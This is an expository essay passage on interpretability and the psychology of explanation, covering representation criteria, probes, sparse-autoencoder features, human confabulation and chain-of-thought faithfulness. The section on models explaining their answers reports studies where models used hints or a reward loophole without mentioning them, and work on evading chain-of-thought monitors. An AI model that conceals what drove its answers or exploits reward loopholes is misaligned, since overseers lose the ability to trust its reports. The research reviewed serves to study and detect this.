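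*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. Researchers also need to assign activations to variables, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one such assignment can exist for the same pair of models.

### Vehicle and content

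Saying that a network stores "the sum of the first two numbers" treats some of its activations as a representation. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational thing that carries it, from its content, what it stands for. In a fuel gauge, the vehicle is the position of the needle and the content is the amount of fuel in the tank.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both the content of a representation (what it represents) and its vehicle (the internal state that carries the content). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* warns that the word can mean a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, or a direction in a network's activations. Whether a language model represents its user's age is a question about content, and whether it does so with one neuron or many is a question about vehicles. Someone who reports "an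 age feature" may have answered only one of these questions.

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson describes the same gap in brain research. A network trained to classify sounds may predict activity in the brain's auditory areas better than any model designed by hand. Since nobody chose the network's features, we don't know in advance what they represent. Critics say this leaves neuroscientists with two systems they don't understand, the brain and the network, instead of one.

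The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for saying that a vehicle represents a property in a given task:

- **Information.** The vehicle carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to carry out the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The vehicle can get the property wrong.

A fuel gauge meets all three conditions if we count the driver as part of the system. The needle varies with the fuel, the driver relies on it to decide when to refuel, and it can stick at "full" when the tank is empty.

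Misrepresentation is the least obvious criterion and the hardest to test. Suppose that the network for comparing pairs wrongly treats one particular frown and one particular smile as the same expression. We could say that it represents "same expression" and has made a mistake, or that it represents a slightly different property, "same expression, or this frown with this smile", and never makes a mistake. The second description fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the first. A larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it, or the simpler description may better predict new cases. On the historical account of function, one could also appeal to what training selected the vehicle for.

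### Why reading a property doesn't show use

Researchers often look for representations by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. This meets the first of Harding's criteria but doesn't show whether the second is met.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a language model with an added neuron that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does. Trained networks probably contain few neurons with no effect at all, but they can easily contain information that plays no part in a particular task. Concluding that a model uses information because a probe can read it would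 be similar to the mistake about the transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen.

A probe's success may also reflect its own computation rather than what the model represents. The pixels of a photograph contain the information that it shows a cat, and a powerful enough probe could extract it, but we would not say that the camera represents cats. Researchers have tried to deal with this by limiting a probe's complexity or by checking how well it can memorise random labels. As Sutter and colleagues note, researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and alignment maps have revived the dispute.

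Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. If pushing activations along a direction changes the output, then that direction can affect the output, but the network may not normally send information that way, as the false carry illustrates. Removing the information at its normal strength is a more direct test. But removal can miss interchangeable copies of the information, as it can in circuits, so a convincing case would also include swaps between ordinary inputs and a search for such copies.

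### The criteria applied to a Golden Gate Bridge feature

Many internal features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a rule for when it becomes active and a direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature they associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when text in several languages mentioned the bridge and when the model received pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

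The feature meets the information criterion fairly well, since it responds to the same bridge in quite different inputs. To be confident about its content, we would also need to know how it responds to other bridges, to San Francisco without the bridge, and to weak or indirect references. The examples that activate a feature most strongly don't show what its weaker activity means.

The evidence that the model uses the feature is less direct. Fixing the feature at ten times its maximum shows that its direction can change what the model writes, but the model never reaches that level by itself. A more informative test would switch the feature off while the model answers an ordinary question, such as what colour the bridge is, and compare the effect with that of switching off other features. The swap that changed Haiku's predicted year was better in this respect because it replaced one feature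 with a similar one. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could combine a direction that detects one thing with a direction that steers another. If so, a label could correctly describe when a feature is active but misdescribe what the feature does.

One could argue that the forced activity already shows misrepresentation, because the feature signalled a bridge in conversations unrelated to bridges. A mistake the model makes without interference would be more convincing evidence. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate. Suppose a photograph of it activates the feature, the model places the bridge in San Francisco, and switching the feature off removes the error. We could then say that the feature had misrepresented Lisbon's bridge. If the feature were active but the model still placed the bridge in Lisbon, the feature's content might really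 be "red suspension bridge".

This evidence makes the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" a good hypothesis about the feature's content, but it does not yet establish that the model normally uses the feature as a representation of the bridge.

### Whether trained networks have neat levels

Marr's scheme suits a cash register partly because the register's designers decided that it should add, then chose a method, then built the parts. Nobody made these decisions for a trained network, so there may be no simple algorithm that explains how its weights produce its outputs.

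Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly assume the opposite. Their principle of explanatory optimism conjectures that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new cases, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. They allow for exceptions, since a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb. Researchers have to find out how common such exceptions are for each behaviour.

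Haiku's addition can also be described in more than one way at the computational level. Its method fails whenever its rough estimate is too far off, so we could say that Haiku computes addition and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it computes a different function that usually agrees with addition. The first description isn't obviously favoured by the model's training, which rewarded predicting the next word and may have included texts with wrong sums. We say "addition" mainly because that is what users want. The second description may be more useful for predicting the model's errors.

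The doubt about whether a network has a single right decomposition also applies to levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* suggests that a model's answer often comes from a web of small routines that proved useful across many tasks, with no privileged level of description. Geiger and colleagues similarly treat algorithms as descriptions that can be more or less detailed. Gradient descent, for instance, has several versions, each with settings that a programmer must choose. Three may therefore be only a convenient number of levels. The distinction between levels is still useful because a claim about a model's outputs needs different evidence from a claim about its steps.

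The same paper recommends borrowing methods from cognitive science as well as its concepts. Psychologists usually can't observe mental processes directly, so they design tasks on which different algorithms produce different errors. For example, someone who adds by the school method tends to make more mistakes when there are more digits to carry. If a language model's errors didn't increase with carrying, that would count against the school method before researchers had examined any activations. The result could save them from training maps to find a carry that the model doesn't compute, though it wouldn't show which algorithm the model uses.

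### Claims that these standards would rule out

Suppose a probe predicts applicants' sex from the lender's network with 90% accuracy. Under these standards, an auditor could not conclude that the network uses sex to set scores, because the information may be present only because sex correlates with income and occupation. The lender also could not clear itself by showing that no internal feature represents sex. Several features that are not about sex could together lower women's chances of a loan, and this would be visible only in the decisions. An auditor would therefore need to examine the outputs to determine whether the lender treats women worse. Analysis at the algorithmic level can help explain that finding but not replace it.

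To claim that they had found an algorithm, researchers would need more than a high rate of successful swaps. They would also have to state how complicated their maps were, try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network, and test it on new kinds of input. The perfect alignments with random language models would fail, because a network that has learned nothing can't be following the algorithm. The false carry would pass some of these tests, but the result of removing it would count against it. A result that depended only on a rotation and still worked on unfamiliar inputs would be much stronger.

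A feature's label would count as a hypothesis until someone had tested how the model uses the feature and when the feature is in error. A large share of existing labels would remain hypotheses, because software can produce thousands of them, more than researchers can test carefully. Researchers could test only the features on which a decision depends, such as one that an auditor cites as the cause of a refusal.

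Probes would still be useful for monitoring. If a lender finds that its network contains information about applicants' sex, it knows that the network could start using that information after further training, and it can check the scores again after each round.

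## How people explain, judge explanations and report on themselves

An auditor may correctly establish which facts a lender's network used and still write a report that misleads readers. Whether an explanation works depends partly on what people ask for, what they find convincing and what they do with the answer. Psychologists have run experiments on these questions for decades. Some also examine how people explain their own decisions, and these explanations resemble the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

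### What people want when they ask why

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, concentrating on everyday explanations of particular events. One of his main findings is that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative the foil. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it didn't choose "beetle". A good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs doesn't explain why the program didn't choose "octopus". If the user asks that, the right reply is that the program only classifies insects, spiders and similar animals.

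The baseline in a Shapley calculation is also a foil, but an analyst chooses it, usually without asking the applicant whom she was comparing herself with.

There is some direct evidence that people think in contrasts. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had sent one of them through a gate. The participants' eyes followed the path that ball would have taken without the collision.

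People also explain events selectively. They rarely expect the complete cause, and they pick one or two causes from a very large number, with some bias. Miller writes that probabilities "probably don't matter", meaning that citing them is less effective than citing causes, though the truth and likelihood of an explanation still matter. An applicant who is told "Thirty per cent of applicants like you default" will probably be unsatisfied unless the lender adds why they default. This is a problem for machine learning, because a model may have learned only the correlation.

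Explaining is a social activity, in which the explainer relies on beliefs about what the other person already knows. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern the quality, quantity, relevance and manner of what people say. Listeners assume that a speaker follows these maxims, so they draw conclusions from what she chooses to mention. If she explains something they already understand, they may wonder whether they had misunderstood it. A loan applicant whose letter mentions the age of her bank account will assume that it counted against her, even if the lender included it only for completeness.

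These findings describe what people look for in an explanation. An applicant might well be satisfied with a letter that has those features but omits most of the factors behind the decision.

### One cause or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how strongly people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Students played doctors on a planet with 750 aliens and chose the most satisfying explanation for one alien's symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, and a third causes only the spots.

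When Lombrozo gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. That is a sensible choice, because having one disease is more likely than having two if all three are equally rare. In the next experiment she therefore stated how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme condition, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the number of aliens with both of the others is about

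(610/750) × (620/750) × 750 ≈ 504

which is ten times the number with the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students in this condition preferred the single disease.

| How likely the pair was, compared with the single disease | What the students knew or had to choose | Chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth as likely | Frequency of each disease | 94% |
| 1.5 times as likely | Frequency of each disease | 61% |
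| Twice as likely | Frequency of each disease | 67% |
| Ten times as likely | Frequency of each disease | 39% |
| 1.5 times as likely | Also how many aliens had both diseases | 17% |
| 1.5 times as likely | Had to choose the "most likely" explanation | 46% |

The first four rows come from groups of only 18 students, so the difference between 61% and 67% is too small to be meaningful. Across all eight groups in that experiment, the students behaved as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one. They took the frequencies into account, but needed a lot of evidence to favor the complex explanation. Most could do the necessary arithmetic, since 69% solved a similar problem afterwards.

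The choice also seems to have affected what people remembered. In another version, students saw pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the pair put this figure at 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease put it at 19%. Lombrozo thinks that choosing the single disease inflated the estimate, rather than a high estimate leading students to choose it, because the error appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable.

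Whether people prefer simple explanations depends on the causal structure. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, as in the story about Treda. It was weaker when one cause or two joint causes explained a single effect, and it reversed for another causal structure.

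"We refused you because of your missed payments" is appealing in the same way as the single-disease explanation. It names one cause that is enough for the refusal, so the applicant has no reason to look for a second. Most of the preference for a single disease disappeared when Lombrozo told participants explicitly how common the combination was (fifth row of the table). A lender might similarly help by telling the applicant that either problem alone was enough for the refusal.

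### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
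2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Later researchers calculated from two of the experiments that the effect was about half a standard deviation, a moderate size in psychology. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. The usual explanation is that they know in general what a thing does and mistake this for knowing how it works.

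Education does not reliably stop people from overestimating how well they understand things. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, though not everyday topics. They also cite evidence that people overrate their understanding of something when they think others in their community understand it well. An official who knows that the lender's engineers have studied a network might feel that she understands it too.

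In three preregistered studies reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also gave lower ratings to their knowledge of unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general rather than show them particular gaps in their knowledge. If so, the attempt would still be a useful warning to an auditor, but a fall in her rating of how well she understands a network wouldn't show which part she had misunderstood.

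Answers from machines may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, especially if they mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Martens and colleagues worry about a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system because the explanation agrees with her own view of the case, even though the system reached its advice in some other way.

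Irrelevant technical detail can make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without a remark about the brain that added nothing to the argument. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to laypeople and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. A circuit diagram might have the same effect on readers, which researchers could test by showing some of them a diagram from an unrelated task.

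People find an explanation more satisfying if it is simple, agrees with what they already think and sounds scientific, but an explanation can have all these qualities without matching the model at all.

### Decisions made with model explanations

People sometimes make better decisions when they see an explanation. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suspected that it might be using the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

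Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see how it weighted them, but everyone got the same predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. In general, people who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

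Understanding a model better can leave a person less able to use it well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations in tasks where people and the AI system were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. People did better with the system's advice than without it. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further, and it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

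More recent experiments with language models had similar results. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

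*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, describes a preregistered experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both the model's correct and wrong answers. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

These studies suggest that explanations reliably increase people's confidence but improve their decisions only under certain conditions. The main condition is probably that the explanation makes an error easy to see. Nobody needs special knowledge to see that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced blind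 trust when checking the answer with them was much easier than solving the maze alone. A list of Shapley values doesn't usually make errors easy to see; an applicant, for example, would need the lender's model to check whether missed payments deserved 45 points.

### Explaining by beliefs and goals

Miller's review also covers the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain intentional actions differently from other events. If a woman trips on the stairs, they cite a cause, such as a loose step. If she sells her car, they cite her reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that led her to do it, such as believing that the bus was cheaper and wanting to save money. They may also mention the background to those reasons, such as growing up poor, or whatever made the action possible. Miller reports an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people will expect machines to explain themselves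 in these terms too, because people assign human traits to machines.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as a rational agent can make its behavior easier to predict. He distinguished three stances for making such predictions. From the physical stance, one calculates the effect of physical laws on the system's parts. From the design stance, one relies on what the parts are for, as when reading a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one assumes the system is rational and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. A chess program's next move is very hard to predict from its electrical states, but much easier if one assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules and the position.

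Zerilli argues that explanations of this kind are often sufficient for judging a machine's decision. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. When an institution puts a machine in a human official's place, the same standards of explanation should apply to both unless there is a special reason against it.
2. People judge officials' decisions by their stated beliefs and aims. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what it hoped to protect, and scans of the councillors' brains would be no use to them.
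3. Such explanations work because they are short enough to understand and because they help people predict what the official would do in other cases.
4. An explanation of a network's output can also have these two properties.
5. So it can be enough for judging whether the output was justified, for someone who knows the standards of the field.

Zerilli treats a network as having a belief if something plays the part of that belief when we predict what the network will do. He doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs. The wolf classifier "believes" that snow indicates a wolf, and anyone who knows this can both predict its mistakes and see that the reason is bad. Goals are less interesting, since a network that scores prisoners for parole, for example, has only the goal of assigning scores.

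Such an explanation may not match the computation, but Zerilli argues that it can be highly idealised as long as it tracks what the system does, and that it should be at least as predictive as the reasons human officials give. This is a fair reply when the question is whether a rule is acceptable. For example, the explanation "The system treats either a low income or missed payments as a sign of default and aims to avoid defaults" correctly predicts all four of the lender's decisions, and someone can use it to argue that income should not count.

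But that sentence is equally true of the formula and of the two-check program, which never checks the refused applicant's income, so she can't learn from the sentence which of her data the lender used. One of Zerilli's own examples has a similar problem. In it, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cites race may predict the scores well, and Zerilli calls it misleading to some degree but still valuable, because it reveals the correlation. A person who wants to correct the model would also need to know that race isn't one of its inputs, since there would be no race variable to remove.

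Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary, for example to repair a malfunction or interpret a strange correlation. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Knowing that the model "believed" this didn't help anyone judge its advice. The association probably arose because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so concluding that they needed less care would have been dangerous.

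The argument is also limited to supervised models, such as those that score or classify people. Zerilli assumes that these models are too simple to have hidden motives, so their good faith is not a concern. This reasoning does not extend to a language model that writes its own explanation, because the explanation is another output and may have little to do with how the model produced the output it is explaining.

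### People who misreport their reasons

People's explanations of their own behavior can also miss what influenced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected experiments that compared known influences on people's behavior with the influences people reported. In one, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

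In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, which for some included the pair "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, these students were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". They gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked people who had not taken part what would influence someone in such situations. These outsiders' guesses were similar to the participants' reports, including the mistakes. This suggests that the participants hadn't observed the causes of their own choices. They had probably worked out a plausible cause from general knowledge, as the outsiders had. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account a confabulation.

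Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced confabulations more directly in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials they secretly handed over the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and some justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had.

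These results don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Critics of the stocking experiment pointed out that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the last one. Position would then have affected their choice through the order in which they looked, so their denials may have been less mistaken than they seem. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking about while solving a problem aloud. People are much less reliable when asked afterwards about causes they never paid attention to.

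### Language models that explain their own answers

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, although its circuit combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders applies here. A different model that had never seen the sum would probably have given the same description, because it is common in texts about arithmetic. The description is therefore evidence of how people teach addition rather than of how Haiku added the numbers.

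Haiku gave that explanation after the fact. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and this looks more like thinking aloud. If a chain of thought is faithful, it should mention whatever changed the answer. Researchers usually test this in four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D.
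3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how often the chain of thought admits that the model used the hint.

In an early study of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

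In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints they use to answer questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

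How often models mention a hint depends on the hint and on what counts as mentioning it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion in 59% of cases, whereas a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length did so in 7%. Such training seems to make models report these influences more often, though they still often leave them out.

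Planted hints may be an artificial test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and justified each answer with different facts or standards. This happened in about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Models may be much more consistent in normal use than the tests with hints suggest, although they can also give false reasons for consistent answers.

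A model can also easily copy the answer a hint suggests without writing anything about the hint. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, distinguishes such cases from tasks that are too hard for a model to do without written steps. In those tasks, the chain of thought is part of the computation, so the model has difficulty hiding what it is doing. A written step that the model needs is therefore better evidence of how it reached its answer than a reason it could have left out. Ericsson and Simon make a similar distinction for people.

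All these measurements concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the written reasoning of later models may mention what influenced their answers more or less often. A lender that uses a language model would have to repeat the test on that model. The lender could, for example, change only the applicant's sex, look for cases where the recommendation changes, and count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions sex.

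### Whether models can observe themselves

A model's report about itself might be correct by luck or because it reflects general information about language models. To count as introspection, the report should depend on the internal state it describes and be more accurate than what an outsider could infer. Experiments that apply this standard have had mixed results.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and a second model to predict the first one's answers. The first model was better at predicting itself, even though the second had learned from examples of the first model's behavior. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and about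 which words were likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models computed. A model's replies matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of a very similar model.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used interventions instead in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated task. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Its reports do seem to depend on its internal state, but they miss too many cases to be a good basis for an explanation.

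Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason for it. The model had apparently checked its earlier activations, which is a kind of introspection, but changing them could also make it confabulate.

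### Tests that include people

Evaluators often ask users whether they like an explanation or find it clear. The psychological experiments suggest that such ratings partly measure simplicity and familiarity. Mueller and colleagues recommend having people predict what the AI system will do, then interviewing them about how they think it works. Researchers could easily test the refused applicant's letter this way by asking readers what would happen to someone with a low income and no missed payments. Most readers of "we refused you because of your missed payments" would wrongly answer "approved". Readers told that either a low income or missed payments was enough for refusal should answer correctly.

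A good test also needs cases where the model is wrong. If the lender's staff see only correct scores, an explanation that makes them trust every score will look like a success. In the apartment experiments, the harm appeared only when the model made a large mistake.

Comparison groups are just as important. One group should see no explanation, and another could see one made for a different model, much as Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and random networks. If people are as satisfied with that explanation as with the one made for the model being studied, their satisfaction isn't evidence that either is faithful. Mueller and colleagues add that experiments often force participants to work out an explanation for themselves, so even the group shown no explanation may learn from the task.

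Researchers can similarly test a model's reports about itself by asking a second model, or a person, to explain the same answer without access to the first model's internal states. If this outsider gives the same reasons, as one would expect for Haiku's account of addition, the self-report has added nothing. If the first model explains its answer better, researchers can change the supposed cause and see whether both the answer and the stated reason change.

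Tests on people cannot replace tests on the model, because people can predict every decision correctly and still be wrong about how the model reached it.

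## Whether interpretability needs theories of explanation

Most interpretability researchers test explanations on models and on people without reading any philosophy, law or psychology. Some philosophers and computer scientists want the field to adopt theories of explanation from these disciplines. Others think the theories would add little, or that nobody can meet their requirements.

### Assumptions already in use

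Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers already rely on assumptions about explanation, and that these can mislead them if left unexamined. For example, when finer settings of a sparse autoencoder split one feature into several narrower ones, researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume the network has one true set of features. If it doesn't, the splitting may be no more of a problem than the extra streets on a more detailed map.

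Williams and colleagues also describe a case where philosophy changed the experiments. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and they presented this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes had trouble with new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the trouble with new statements, and intervened on the activations to test whether the model used the information the probes read. This is decent evidence that a theory can improve an experiment, but supporters of philosophy chose the example, and noticing that the probes generalised badly did not require philosophy.

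Mittelstadt and colleagues base their case on the people who receive explanations. They cite research that treats everyday explanation as a conversation, in which people also argue about whether a claim is true or relevant. They conclude that tools should let people ask further questions and contest a decision. A loan applicant who learns that she needed both a higher income and a clean record could then ask what would happen with a clean record alone. They also warn that the explainer may use the conversation to discourage objections. If a lender offered a friendly dialogue but gave no one the power to change the decision, applicants could be worse off than with a plain letter.

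### A list of explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two research groups explained the same model by mechanisms that contradict each other. Both explanations looked valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them. The paper therefore proposes a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true rather than just more appealing to researchers. The list draws on Bayesian probability theory, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel's account of laws.

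| Virtue | What it requires of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable |
| Descriptiveness | It does so for each observation taken by itself |
| Co-explanation | It makes the observations more probable together than they would be separately |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out much that could have happened |
| Power | It rules out a lot about single observations |
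| Unification | It rules out a lot by connecting different observations |
| Prior probability | It fits what researchers already know |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that its authors did not have |
| Falsifiability | Some test could refute it |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
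| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles |

Most of these have a formula. For co-explanation, it is

log [ *P*(all the data | *E*) / product of *P*(each observation | *E*) ]

where *E* is the explanation. Suppose that a lender refuses two applicants with identical records. One explanation is that it tosses a coin for each applicant, which gives the two refusals together a probability of ¼. Another is that it applies one rule to all such records, and that the rule is equally likely to be strict or lenient. Each refusal by itself still has a probability of ½, but so do both together. With logarithms to base 2, the coin scores 0 and the rule scores 1.

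Oddly, the formula also gives the one-line loan score a 0, the same as the coin, because the loan score assigns each refusal a probability of 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise a complete record of a network's calculations for treating every input separately. That criticism seems right, but their formula would count equally against the loan score, even though it covers all applicants with a single rule.

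An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures complexity. The statement that missed payments add 40 points is hard to vary as part of an explanation of the scores, because 39 would give wrong scores. As part of an explanation of the decisions it is easy to vary, since any number from 30 upwards leads to the same four decisions. Whether an explanation has this virtue therefore depends on the explanandum.

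The virtues can also favour a false explanation when the data are too limited. The school method of addition is a simple, consistent and fruitful account of the sums that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right, but it misdescribes the steps Haiku takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that an explanation must first meet their conditions for mechanistic interpretability, and that the data should include the model's internal activations. The virtues are a better guide once the activations are included, but it is mainly the activations that rule out the school method.

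### How current methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four methods by how far each takes the virtues into account, using a rubric with three grades. These are some of their ratings:

| | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows causes step by step | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Can be falsified | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Uses general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

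Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member to represent each group. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better, but researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason, and some features have little effect on the model's output. Circuit studies trace causes well but mostly explain one task at a time, even when two tasks share components.

Researchers can use compact proofs to evaluate explanations that come from other methods. They turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation gives a figure closer to the true accuracy, or a proof that takes less computation. For example, a credit model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has too many input combinations to check. But if researchers can prove from the weights that only ten inputs affect the decision, they need to check only 1,024.

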